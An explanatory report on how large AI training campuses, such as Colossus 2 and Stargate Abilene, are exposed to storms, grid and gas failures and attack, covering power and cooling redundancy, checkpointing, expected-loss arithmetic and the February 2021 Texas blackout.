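# Physical exposure of giant AI training campuses to attack, sabotage and natural hazards

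## What a training campus is and how its exposure is measured

A training campus is a group of neighbouring buildings that one operator runs as a single site and whose AI chips can work together on one model. The companies with the most capable models do much of their training at a small number of these campuses. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars each and can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. Each campus depends on its own substation and cooling plant, and often its own gas supply, so a single storm, grid failure, act of sabotage or missile strike could take a noticeable share of the world's AI computing out of service. The severity would depend on how the parts of the campus fit together and what a training run needs from them.

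### The parts of a campus

Most AI chips are GPUs, which were first designed for graphics, though some companies use custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Operators mount the chips in cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction from a research institute that tracks the industry, describes a common type of rack that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and covers half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Operators pack the chips this tightly because chips training the same model constantly exchange results. Cables and switches carry that traffic between racks and between buildings.

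A substation connects the site to the high-voltage grid. Many operators also build gas-fired power plants next to their campuses, sometimes because the turbines arrive sooner than the grid connection. Backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during outages. Operators once sized these to power the whole site, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup capacity sometimes falls well short of peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

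Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or evaporative towers then release the heat outdoors. A site that loses cooling has to shut down its chips even if it still has full power. An operator can add redundancy to any of these systems, meaning spare capacity that takes over when a part fails.

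The usual measure of a campus's size is its IT power, the electricity in megawatts (MW) that its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and losses. Total demand is 20 to 50% higher. Companies often announce total demand, or a figure planned for a later year, which is one reason published figures for the same site differ.

### Why a training run stops as a whole

Training consists of a very large number of small corrections to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In synchronous training, the usual arrangement at large scale, all the chips make each correction together. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping such runs going through failures, sets out the standard layout: N groups of M chips, with one complete copy of the model spread across each group. At every step group number i receives its own slice of the data and computes a gradient gᵢ, the change in the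 parameters that would reduce the model's error on that slice. The groups then pool their results,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and every copy of the model applies the same correction g. No group can start the next step until the pooled result arrives.

One failed server therefore typically interrupts its whole group, and in a fully synchronous run the other groups then stand idle. *MoFa* (2025) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Larger runs fail more often because they contain more parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a run of that size, with up to 10 minutes to recover each time. If every recovery took 10 minutes, the run would lose more than a third of its time to restarts.

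Engineers limit the work lost to failures by using checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. The system writes the model's state to durable storage at intervals. After a failure, as *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes, the run returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. If the system saves a checkpoint every T hours and failures occur at random, the run loses an average of T/2 hours of work per failure, plus the time needed to restart. Saving more often reduces the loss but slows training.

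Newer designs avoid stopping every group of chips when one fails. In the 100,000-GPU system, the healthy groups keep training while the failed group copies the current state directly from them, which cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3. But if a whole campus loses power, no chip still holds the current state, so the run has to restart from its last stored checkpoint.

Losing only part of a campus can have the same effect. Engineers often divide a model into stages, with different chips holding different layers. If every chip holding a given stage fails at once, the live model is missing those layers, even if most of the campus is still running. If complete copies of the model survive, the operator can regroup the remaining chips and continue more slowly.

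A checkpoint protects the work already done if a copy is stored where the same fire or strike cannot reach it, but it does not replace the lost computing capacity. A company with a safe checkpoint and no campus must find a comparable number of free chips elsewhere, take chips from other work, or wait. After a large failure, recovery time (the time from the loss of a site's computing capacity to its return) therefore usually matters more than the hours of training lost since the last checkpoint.

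### How large the largest sites are

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. Campuses are hard to hide from satellites because their cooling equipment stands outdoors in long rows. The five largest sites in its data as of late November 2026 are listed below.

| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (thousand H100-equivalents) | Approximate capital cost |
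|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | $24 billion |

An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The costs follow from Epoch's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Most of a campus's cost is in its machines, and the price of a megawatt is a poor guide to how much computing it supports. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because its chips do more computing per watt.

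Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On 6 November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The gap between the top two sites is well within the margin of error, so their order is uncertain.

In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the leading system at about 300 MW; the late-November leader has roughly four times that. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, doubling every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of eight to thirteen months. Their estimate rests on only six record-setting moments, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months. The biggest campus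 under construction should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, only about half of what the power trend predicts for that date, though Campos and Cottier treat the shortfall as weak evidence of a slowdown.

Operators add this capacity in blocks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings of 103 MW each, brought into service over about thirteen months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows a similar progression, from seven buildings in June 2025 to eighteen in October 2026. An accident confined to one building therefore disables at most a fraction of the campus. To threaten the whole campus, an event has to affect something the buildings share.

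Epoch tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the top five hold 4.4 gigawatts, or 28%. The database covers an estimated 46% of world AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If computing capacity is proportional to power, the top five hold roughly an eighth of the world total, though the share could be as low as a twelfth or as high as a fifth. Epoch looks hardest for the biggest sites, so the capacity missing from the database is probably mostly at smaller ones, but it could have missed a large campus outside the United States.

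A large site does not necessarily host one large training run. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Many sites split their chips between several customers, or between training new models and answering users' requests. A few companies have also trained a single model across several campuses, but only at scales below the frontier. The loss of a 1,000 MW site might therefore end one huge run, or it might interrupt a dozen smaller jobs and a popular chatbot.

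### Four terms for risk

Risk analysts distinguish between hazard, exposure, vulnerability and consequence. A hazard is an event that could do harm, such as a storm, a grid emergency or a drone strike. Exposure is how much of value a hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how likely a site is to be damaged or stopped if a given hazard reaches it, and consequence is the loss that follows once the site has stopped. People often call a site "vulnerable" when they mean that it stands in a dangerous place, is expensive, or would take a long time to rebuild.

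Suppose two campuses are each worth $40 billion. The first stands on a remote plain in a peaceful country and has thin walls, a single power line and no spare equipment. The second has reinforced buildings and a duplicate of every supply, but it is within drone range of a war. The first is much more vulnerable because almost any serious event that reached it would stop it, though such events are rare there. The second faces many more serious events but would survive most of them. Exposure depends on the hazard. The second site has $40 billion exposed to drone strikes and the first has practically nothing, while for ice storms the reverse could easily be true. A stoppage might have the same consequences at both sites, or worse ones at the second if repair crews cannot reach it.

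### Expected yearly loss

To compare the two, an analyst needs a common unit. The standard one is the expected yearly loss:

L = f × p × C

Here f is the frequency of the hazard at that site, in events per year; p, the vulnerability, is the chance that one event stops the site; and C, the consequence, is the cost of the stoppage, which includes repairs and grows with recovery time. Exposure limits C, because the site can lose only what the hazard can reach. For a site with several hazards, the analyst calculates L for each and adds the results.

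Suppose a serious hazard reaches the remote campus once in twenty years and has an 80% chance of stopping it, while the fortified campus faces two attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of stopping it. If every stoppage costs $500 million, the remote campus loses an average of $20 million a year (0.05 × 0.8 × $500 million) and the fortified campus loses $100 million (2 × 0.1 × $500 million). Halving the fortified campus's vulnerability would still leave it losing $50 million a year. With these invented figures, the remote campus has the lower expected loss despite its flimsy building. Money would help the remote campus if spent on better walls and spare parts, and the fortified campus if spent on a different location.

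This method is less useful for rare events, partly because an average doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare, very large ones. A certain bill of $80 million every year has the same expected value as a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $40 billion, but a company can budget for the yearly bill and might not survive the $40 billion loss. Nobody knows f, either. Campuses above 1,000 MW have existed only since the second half of 2026, so their history contains almost no information about it. After n years without an event, yearly rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence. If all 99 of the sites that Epoch tracks ran for two years without a total loss, those 198 site-years would still be consistent with rates of up to 1.5% a year. The expected loss for a $40 billion campus could then be anything from close to zero to $600 million a year. Analysts therefore use evidence from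 older kinds of infrastructure, such as power stations and refineries, and the answer depends heavily on which they pick.

Strengthening a building doesn't change how often hurricanes hit it, but it can change how often attackers do, because they look for sites where they are likely to succeed and do a lot of damage. For attacks, f therefore depends on p and C at every possible target. Suppose two identical sites each have a 50% chance of being shut down if struck, and an enemy is equally likely to choose either for a single strike. If the first owner cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, the enemy will strike the second site instead. The first owner's expected loss falls to zero and the second's doubles, so the total stays the same. Analysts can still use the formula to rank the likely damage from a given strike, but they have to estimate the number of strikes by judging what the attacker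 wants and fears, because past frequencies can't supply it.

### What concentration changes

Putting many chips in one place makes each failure larger, even if it doesn't make failures more likely. Suppose one campus of 1,000 MW and ten separate campuses of 100 MW each have a 2% chance per campus of a long stoppage in any year. The expected loss is 20 MW of capacity a year in both cases. The chance that at least one of the ten small campuses stops is about 18%, against 2% for the single large one, but when one of the ten stops, 90% of the capacity is still running. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is negligible.

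How much that difference matters depends on how cost grows with the size of the loss. If losing 1,000 MW cost exactly ten times as much as losing 100 MW, an owner who cared only about average losses would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. For training, cost probably grows faster than that. A company that loses a tenth of its chips can shrink its run or borrow capacity from other work, but one that loses nearly all of them has nowhere to load its checkpoint and may not find a spare gigawatt to rent. A large campus may also attract an attacker who would ignore a small one, so concentration may raise the frequency f as well as the cost C. However, one big site is simpler to network and may be cheaper to build than several small ones.

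The arithmetic in favour of ten sites also assumes that the sites are independent. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event causes the loss of several supposedly independent supplies or sites. Sites on the same grid or in the path of the same storm are exposed to this. Of the 99 data centers in Epoch's database, 15 are in Texas, 7 in Ohio and 7 in Virginia.

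## Dependence on one substation, pipeline or cooling system

If every building on a campus depends on one substation, gas pipeline or cooling plant, its failure can stop the whole site. Engineers call such a part or supply a single point of failure. Most parts of a campus are not single points of failure. If a campus has eight equal buildings, each served by its own transformer, losing one of those transformers cuts capacity by an eighth. The whole campus would stop if all eight buildings drew their power through one main transformer with no spare and it failed.

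A transformer that serves one building can be a single point of failure for a training run without being one for the whole campus. A run spread across all eight buildings stops when any one of them loses power, at least until engineers regroup the remaining chips. The effect of a failure also depends on how heavily the campus is loaded. A campus using 60% of its cooling capacity can lose a fifth of its chillers without slowing down, but one using all of it has to switch off chips.

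Engineers write N for the number of units needed to carry the full load. If a cooling loop needs four pumps, an N design has four, N+1 has five and 2N has eight. The notation doesn't account for equipment the pumps share, so five pumps on a single pipe still count as N+1, even though a break in the pipe stops all five.

Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*, a widely used grading scheme for data centers, assesses machines separately from the power and cooling paths between them. A Tier I site has no spares. Tier II adds spare machines, but a broken path still affects the site. At Tier III, staff can take any machine or path out of service for planned work without stopping operations, although an unexpected failure can still stop them. Tier IV sites keep running through any single equipment failure. Most data centers follow the Tier III standard, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding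 data center tier classifications*, and can still contain single points of failure.

### Power in

Transformers at the substation lower the incoming voltage, typically to about 34,500 volts for distribution around the campus, and smaller transformers at each data hall lower it again to 480 volts. Large conventional sites commonly have two incoming lines and one more main transformer than they need (N+1). The spare is especially valuable because a replacement can take years to arrive. Two lines protect against a fallen tower, but if both end at the same substation, a fire there can still cut off the site.

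The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, a battery with converters on either side. In a power cut, the UPS usually responds first and backup generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). The battery therefore needs to last only until the generators take over. Equinix, a company that rents out data center space, describes conventional practice in *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026). All its sites have UPS systems at N+1 or better, and its generators can power a whole facility for days or weeks.

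The power supply between the UPS and the racks is often fully duplicated. A Siemens summary of the tiers lists two active power paths at both Tier III and Tier IV. In dual-corded distribution, servers have two power cords and can draw on either path. Converters inside the server then lower the voltage to less than one volt at the chip. A fault at this stage affects one server or rack, so operators rely on spare servers.

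### Heat out

The liquid cooling loop that carries heat from the chips outdoors usually has one more pump and one more chiller than it needs (N+1), but its main pipes may have no duplicate. TechTarget's *Uptime data center tier standards* lists dedicated chillers and heat-rejection equipment among Tier II features. In the Siemens summary, however, only Tier IV requires continuous cooling, which doesn't pause when the power supply changes over.

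Cooling equipment often runs without an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). When the grid fails, batteries keep the chips running and producing heat, but pumps and chillers without a UPS stop until the generators take over. In a room of ordinary racks, the air can absorb the heat for a few minutes, but AI racks are much denser and leave far less time.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes AI campuses that reuse liquid in a closed loop, without evaporation, so they don't need a steady supply of cooling water. A site with evaporative towers does, so relying on one water main can create a single point of failure. A closed loop still needs pumps, chillers and electricity. Problems with power and cooling equipment reportedly took OpenAI's Abilene campus offline for days at a time (Axios, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, 2026).

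### What duplication achieves

Take an invented campus with five systems: a grid connection, main transformers, power distribution, coolant pumps and chillers. Each works 99.9% of the time, and the campus needs all five. Engineers call this a series arrangement. If the systems fail independently, the availability of the campus is the product of the five figures:

A = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The campus is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although each system on its own is down for less than nine.

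If the operator duplicates one system, so that either copy can do the whole job, that system fails only when both copies are down. Its availability rises to 1 − 0.001² = 0.999999, and the campus's yearly outage falls from 44 hours to 35. Duplicating all five systems would in theory reduce the outage to less than three minutes. Duplication helps most when applied to the least reliable system. If the grid connection worked only 99% of the time, the campus would be down for 122 hours a year. Duplicating the connection would save 86 of those hours, while duplicating the chillers would save about nine.

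The three-minute figure depends on the copies failing independently, but one flood or faulty control program can disable both. If 5% of failures hit both copies, the duplicated campus is down for more than two hours a year, about fifty times longer than the simple formula predicts. A third copy in the same room would then be of little use, and the operator would do better to move the second copy somewhere else.

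An annual total also doesn't show how many outages there were or how long each lasted. Forty-four hours could be one long stoppage or 200 interruptions of about 13 minutes each. If a training run needs an extra hour to restart each time, it loses 45 hours to the single stoppage and 244 to the 200 short ones. A UPS prevents many brief interruptions, but only generators or a second supply can help with a two-day stoppage.

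### Why operators of training sites buy less backup

Training is a batch process, and Uptime Institute (2025) notes that end users are unlikely to notice if it fails. The run can resume from its last checkpoint, so the operator mainly loses computing time. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that values a unit of electricity for interruptible work, such as training, at less than a tenth of a unit for work with guaranteed service levels.

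Backup is worth much less at a site that already has high availability, as a rough calculation shows. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) values lost computing at the rental price of an H100 chip, $2.40 an hour, so 100,000 chips are worth $240,000 an hour. Raising their availability from 99% to 99.9% saves 79 hours a year, or about $19 million. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only another eight hours, or $1.9 million. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute says in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) that full backup for campuses above 100 MW often costs tens of millions of dollars to install, before maintenance and fuel. At 99% availability, a site loses 88 hours a year, and backup that prevents most of those outages could pay for itself within a few years. If the site already has 99.9% availability, the chips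 may be obsolete before the backup has paid for itself.

Opening a campus a month late loses 730 hours of computing, about as much as running at 99% availability instead of 99.9% loses over nine years. An operator who can open a month earlier by leaving out the generators therefore has a strong reason to do so.

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) argues that training doesn't need especially dependable power because large clusters of AI chips are already unreliable. This is convincing for short interruptions, since one more restart makes little difference to a run that already stops every few hours because of a bad chip. But technicians can't work around a failed substation in minutes, as they can with a bad chip.

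Backup also helps during maintenance. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarises a discussion in which data center operators noted that a site below Tier III could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity when equipment needs servicing. They also agreed that resilience matters more once a model is serving users. An AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Pandey and colleagues, so an hour's outage costs up to $1.4 million per gigawatt. Selling access to models can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which raises the hourly loss to about $11 million. An operator who leaves out backup for training may regret it when the campus switches to serving users.

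Lawrence expects most builders to keep their backup. He cites Applied Digital, which then hosted cryptocurrency miners and lost more than $60 million in production in early 2024 during outages at sites without redundant power. Holbrook and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, track more than thirty data center designs and see a clear trend towards less redundancy. Both sides have a commercial interest, since the Uptime Institute certifies resilient sites and SemiAnalysis sells data on the AI building boom. Their claims are compatible, though, because Lawrence is describing data center builders in general, while the SemiAnalysis sample includes the designs of the leading AI companies, which have the most to gain from speed.

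### Microsoft's reasoning in Atlanta

When Microsoft announced its Fairwater campus near Atlanta in November 2025, it said it had selected the site with resilient utility power in mind and called it "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99% availability, or 53 minutes of outage a year, and three nines means 99.9%, or almost nine hours. Microsoft says the grid power is dependable enough that it can do without on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies and dual-corded distribution for its GPUs, which saves money and brings the site into service sooner.

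Microsoft's phrase "capable of" describes the design of the Atlanta supply, and the company gave no operating record. US grid availability averaged 99.93% over ten years, according to Pandey and colleagues, which is about six hours of outage a year. To match Microsoft's figure, the Atlanta supply would need about one-seventh of that outage time. That is plausible for a campus on the high-voltage network, because most power cuts start on the local lines that such a campus bypasses.

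If the supply is that good, the economics favour Microsoft. Generators could prevent at most 53 minutes of downtime in an average year, worth roughly $0.7 million for a 636 MW campus at the AI cloud revenue above. That is far less than the yearly cost of a full set of generators. But the average is a poor guide when losses are rare and large. A three-day blackout would cause as much downtime as 82 years at 53 minutes a year, and would cost a campus of that size nearly $60 million. Whether generators would pay for themselves therefore depends almost entirely on how often such a blackout happens.

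### Replacing the grid with gas

By July 2026, 59 data center projects with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts planned to build their own power supply, according to the research firm Cleanview's figures, reported by Axios. Much less is running now, and Holbrook and colleagues expect such plants to supply about 3 gigawatts of US data center capacity by the end of 2026. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030.

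An operator without a grid connection needs one power station to be as reliable as a whole grid. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a campus with a total demand of 200 MW. With 11 MW engines, it might install 26. Normally 23 run at about 80% of their capacity. If one fails, the other 22 raise their output slightly, and three more are available for breakdowns or maintenance. With 30 MW turbines, the campus needs nine, of which seven run, one covers a breakdown and one allows for maintenance. The engine fleet has 43% more capacity than the campus needs and the turbine fleet 35%, both within the IEA's estimate of 30 to 70%. A campus that relied on a single 200 MW turbine would need 100% extra capacity just to survive one breakdown.

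None of these spare machines helps if the gas stops. All 26 engines may depend on the same pipeline branch and meter station, so the pipeline would replace the grid connection as the single point of failure. Most gas plants burn their fuel as it arrives, unlike diesel generators, which have tanks beside them. Batteries typically last two to four hours.

Holbrook and colleagues write that one pipeline typically isn't enough. Depending on the site, the operator may need a second independent feed, liquefied gas stored on the campus, or engines that can also burn another fuel. Under an interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut service when capacity is tight. A firm contract reserves a maximum daily volume at specified delivery points, but it doesn't protect the buyer against a physical break. One planned Texas campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, while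 its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW.

Generators on an isolated site also share an electrical load. Power demand from thousands of synchronised chips rises and falls several times a second. A large grid spreads these swings over many power stations, but an isolated plant has to absorb them all, and they can disturb every generator at once. Operators add batteries, flywheels or similar equipment to smooth out the swings.

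Combining gas and grid power can remove a campus's dependence on either one if each is large enough. Holbrook and colleagues give three examples of combined supply for a 1,000 MW campus. The table compares these with grid-only and gas-only sites, assuming that the gas plant can run separately from the grid and that there is no other backup.

| Supply | Load still running if the grid fails (MW) | Load still running if the gas plant fails (MW) |
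|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 0 | 1,000 |
| Gas only | 1,000 | 0 |
| 250 MW of gas, 1,000 MW grid connection | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 MW of gas, 1,000 MW grid connection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 MW of gas, 250 MW grid connection | 1,000 | 250 |

Each of the three combined campuses has both grid power and its own power plant, but only one can keep running in full if it loses either supply.

Two full power supplies that fail independently are rarely down together. If the grid works 99.93% of the time and the gas plant 99%, both are down for less than four minutes a year. Developers expect much lower reliability. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for 99% or 99.9% availability on their own power, and a tenth of the downtime with a grid connection. A 99% plant would then reach 99.9%, which still means almost nine hours of outage a year. Part of the gap probably comes from grid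 connections too small for the full load, and part from the transformers and switching equipment that both supplies share. A single winter storm can also stop the grid and the gas supply together.

These figures describe plans, and operators have published few results. The developer Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime, at a small Nevada site powered by solar panels and batteries reused from cars, with the grid as backup. Axios reported that a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and switched to diesel generators. A gas-only site would have shut down.

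### Whether larger sites have more single points of failure

Warnings about very large sites often combine the claim that more depends on each site with the claim that each site has more ways to fail completely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, which calls for backup and for spreading data centers across regions, opens with an Amazon outage in Virginia in October 2025 that disrupted millions of websites. The outage is good evidence that a great deal can depend on one site, but the institute says it appeared to be a software fault, so it provides almost no evidence about substations or cooling plants.

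A larger campus has more parts that can break, but most of them work in parallel, so a campus with ten times as many transformers loses a smaller share of its power when one fails. A larger campus doesn't necessarily have more parts that every building depends on.

Spare capacity also costs large sites proportionally less. If generators each work 99% of the time and fail independently, a small site that needs two and owns three has paid for 50% extra capacity and is short of power 0.03% of the time. A large site that needs twenty can buy three spares, or 15% extra, and be short only 0.008% of the time. According to Lawrence, a spare generator at a campus with its own power station costs relatively less than a separate backup fleet that sits mostly unused, partly because the operator can sell some of the extra power to the grid.

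The claim does hold for a single training run that uses the whole campus, because an outage in any building interrupts the run. If each of eight buildings is independently available 99.9% of the time, the campus has 99.9% of its capacity on average, but all eight buildings are available together only 99.2% of the time. The run therefore faces about 70 hours of interruption a year, compared with about nine for a run in one building. Adding more buildings to the run increases its expected interruptions even if the operator duplicates every shared supply.

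A company that can afford several feeds may still lack them. Few places are likely to have two independent pipelines or transmission routes that can each supply a gigawatt, and a company in a hurry may not wait for the second. Operators also open campuses in stages, so a campus that will eventually have a spare for everything can spend its first months without some of those spares. Epoch AI's timeline for one large Texas campus shows the first building in service while the main substation and half of the gas turbines were still under construction.

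## When the regional grid and gas supply fail together

Even a campus with a full grid connection and a full-size gas plant can lose both at once to a common-cause failure. The best-documented cause is severe cold, which raises demand for both gas and electricity as people heat their homes, and can freeze gas wells and power stations. Many of the grid's power stations also burn gas from the same fields and pipelines as the campus.

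### How one storm outweighs ordinary failures

Suppose a campus's grid feed is unavailable 0.1% of the time and its on-site gas plant 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the fraction of time when both are down is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or about 5 minutes a year. Now suppose that once a decade a storm stops both for 48 hours. On average the storm adds

48 hours ÷ 10 years = 4.8 hours a year

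which is about 55 times as much as all the coincidental failures together.

An operator can't tell from separate downtime records how often the grid and the gas plant fail together. A grid feed with 0.1% downtime is unavailable for about 88 hours in ten years, whether those hours are scattered or 48 of them fall in a single storm. The operator needs to know the share of those hours when the gas plant is also down. If the gas plant is down 1% of the time and the two fail independently, that share is 1%. If the storm also shuts the gas plant for all 48 hours, it is about 55%.

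Making the gas plant more reliable barely helps. Raising its availability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the coincidental overlap from 5 minutes a year to about 30 seconds but does not reduce the 4.8 hours. A second gas plant on the same pipeline would not reduce them either. A four-hour battery shortens the storm outage to 44 hours, while diesel generators with two days of fuel on site could cover all of it. Oglethorpe Power, a Georgia utility, is converting four gas turbines to burn diesel as well, with tanks for about 70 hours at full output, after cold snaps limited or cut off gas supplies in the region, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

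If such a storm happens once every fifty years, the average outage falls to just under an hour a year, which is still eleven times as long as the grid and gas supply would both be out by coincidence. Valued at AI cloud revenue, avoiding the outage is then worth about $1.3 million a year per gigawatt, compared with $6.7 million if the storm happens once a decade.

### Texas in February 2021

The February 2021 storm in Texas came close to this worked example. The official report on it is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state.

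Gas production began to fall about a week before the blackouts. Wells started freezing around 7 February, and some producers shut theirs early to protect the equipment. At the low point on 17 February, output in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Pipeline companies mostly build capacity for customers with firm contracts, which many gas-fired power stations lacked. Ice was also stopping wind turbines, but until 14 February enough generation stayed online to meet demand.

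That evening demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW, and in the following hours power stations failed in quick succession. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. To stop the fall, ERCOT began load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February it ordered utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW, but the frequency kept falling. It reached a level at which protective relays disconnect power stations after nine minutes. That would have removed about 17,000 MW of generation, possibly blacking out the whole Texas grid. The frequency stayed below that level for more than four minutes before load shedding brought it back up.

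Load shedding saved the grid but made the gas shortage worse. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they try not to disconnect. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on those lists, so some lost power, which reduced the gas available to power stations. FERC and NERC couldn't establish how much gas production was lost this way. A campus running on its own gas plant could also have lost fuel, even without a grid connection, because its gas would have come through equipment that needed grid power.

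By the evening of 15 February ERCOT had shed 20,000 MW, and load shedding continued for nearly three days. Utilities normally rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long, but these were too large to rotate properly because utilities also had to keep critical customers connected and hold a quarter of the load in reserve for automatic disconnection. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC report at least 210 deaths, most of them linked to the outages, from causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The state health department's estimate is 246, according to Utility Dive, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cites an estimate of more than 700.

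Across Texas and neighbouring states, freezing caused 44% of the generator outages and failures, and fuel problems caused another 31%. Of the freezing outages, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum that the owner had said the unit could withstand. An untested cold-weather rating is therefore weak evidence that a campus's own engines will run in the cold.

The grids next to Texas also lost a lot of generation, but they could import power from places with milder weather. Imports from the east into the Midwest and South Central grid peaked at nearly 13,000 MW, and the two neighbouring operators shed load for hours instead of days. ERCOT could import only a little over 1,000 MW. In such a storm, strong connections to distant regions can help a campus more than another generator on the same gas supply.

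### Later storms

Texas responded in June 2021 with Senate Bill 3, which requires power stations to prepare for severe weather and submit to inspections, and places similar duties on the gas facilities that supply them. State agencies must map the supply chain and write rules on which gas facilities count as critical electricity customers. A facility can qualify only if it has prepared to operate in severe weather.

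ERCOT had made 4,079 inspections of power plants and transmission sites by October 2025, according to Power Magazine. Outages peaked above 30,000 MW in the 2021 storm. In three winter storms in 2024 and 2025, however, outages at gas, coal, nuclear, hydro and battery plants stayed at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 MW.

A larger test came in late January 2026 with Winter Storm Fern. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency and no systemwide outages in Texas, although ice and falling trees caused local ones. Demand was lower than ERCOT had expected, which eased the strain on the grid, because cloud cover kept parts of the state slightly warmer than forecast and schools and businesses closed.

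Other regions had less to spare. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts during the storm, two of them at the highest level. For several days, all gas-fired generation in New England relied on scheduled deliveries of liquefied gas. National gas production fell about 13% at its low point, compared with 28% in 2021, and gas from storage met 30% of demand over ten days. NERC's president, Jim Robb, told Congress that Fern was "a near-miss event". FERC later announced that its joint review with NERC had found strong performance and no significant disruption to the power or gas system, though Robb said in the same announcement that the storms had brought the system "close to the edge".

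Analysts disagree about how well power stations coped with Winter Storm Fern. Wood Mackenzie writes that gas, coal and other thermal plants performed well, and that gas-fired output on 25 January was 25% higher than on the previous Sunday. Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* reports that fossil-fuel plants accounted for most of the generator outages. Both can be right, because a large fleet can increase its output while also having the most breakdowns. The increase also required more gas on the coldest days, when a gas-powered campus would have most needed its own supply.

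Five winters without a repeat of 2021 are weak evidence that the danger has passed, since a once-a-decade storm has a 59% chance of not appearing in any five years. The fall in outages during later storms is better evidence because it suggests that Texas has become less vulnerable, even if the weather hasn't changed. But the improvements have not yet been tested in cold as severe and prolonged as in 2021, and freeze protection for gas equipment remains voluntary in most of North America.

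Skinner (2026) reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that NERC expects higher demand in 21 of the 23 regions it assesses for the winter of 2026–27 but classes none as high risk. She does not list Texas, which was at elevated risk the previous winter, among the regions at that level this time. Walton (2026) explains in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short if transmission or gas pipeline limits coincide with extreme weather.

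The ten-year outlook is worse. NERC's January 2026 assessment, summarised by Power Magazine, projects that peak demand could grow by 224 gigawatts in summer and 245 gigawatts in winter, with data centers and AI driving much of the increase. The winter growth matters more for common-cause failure because homes and power stations already compete for gas in winter.

### Who gives up power in an emergency

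The first block of load that ERCOT shed in 2021 was 1,000 MW. A single gigawatt-scale campus could now free up that much power by switching off, without cutting power to any homes.

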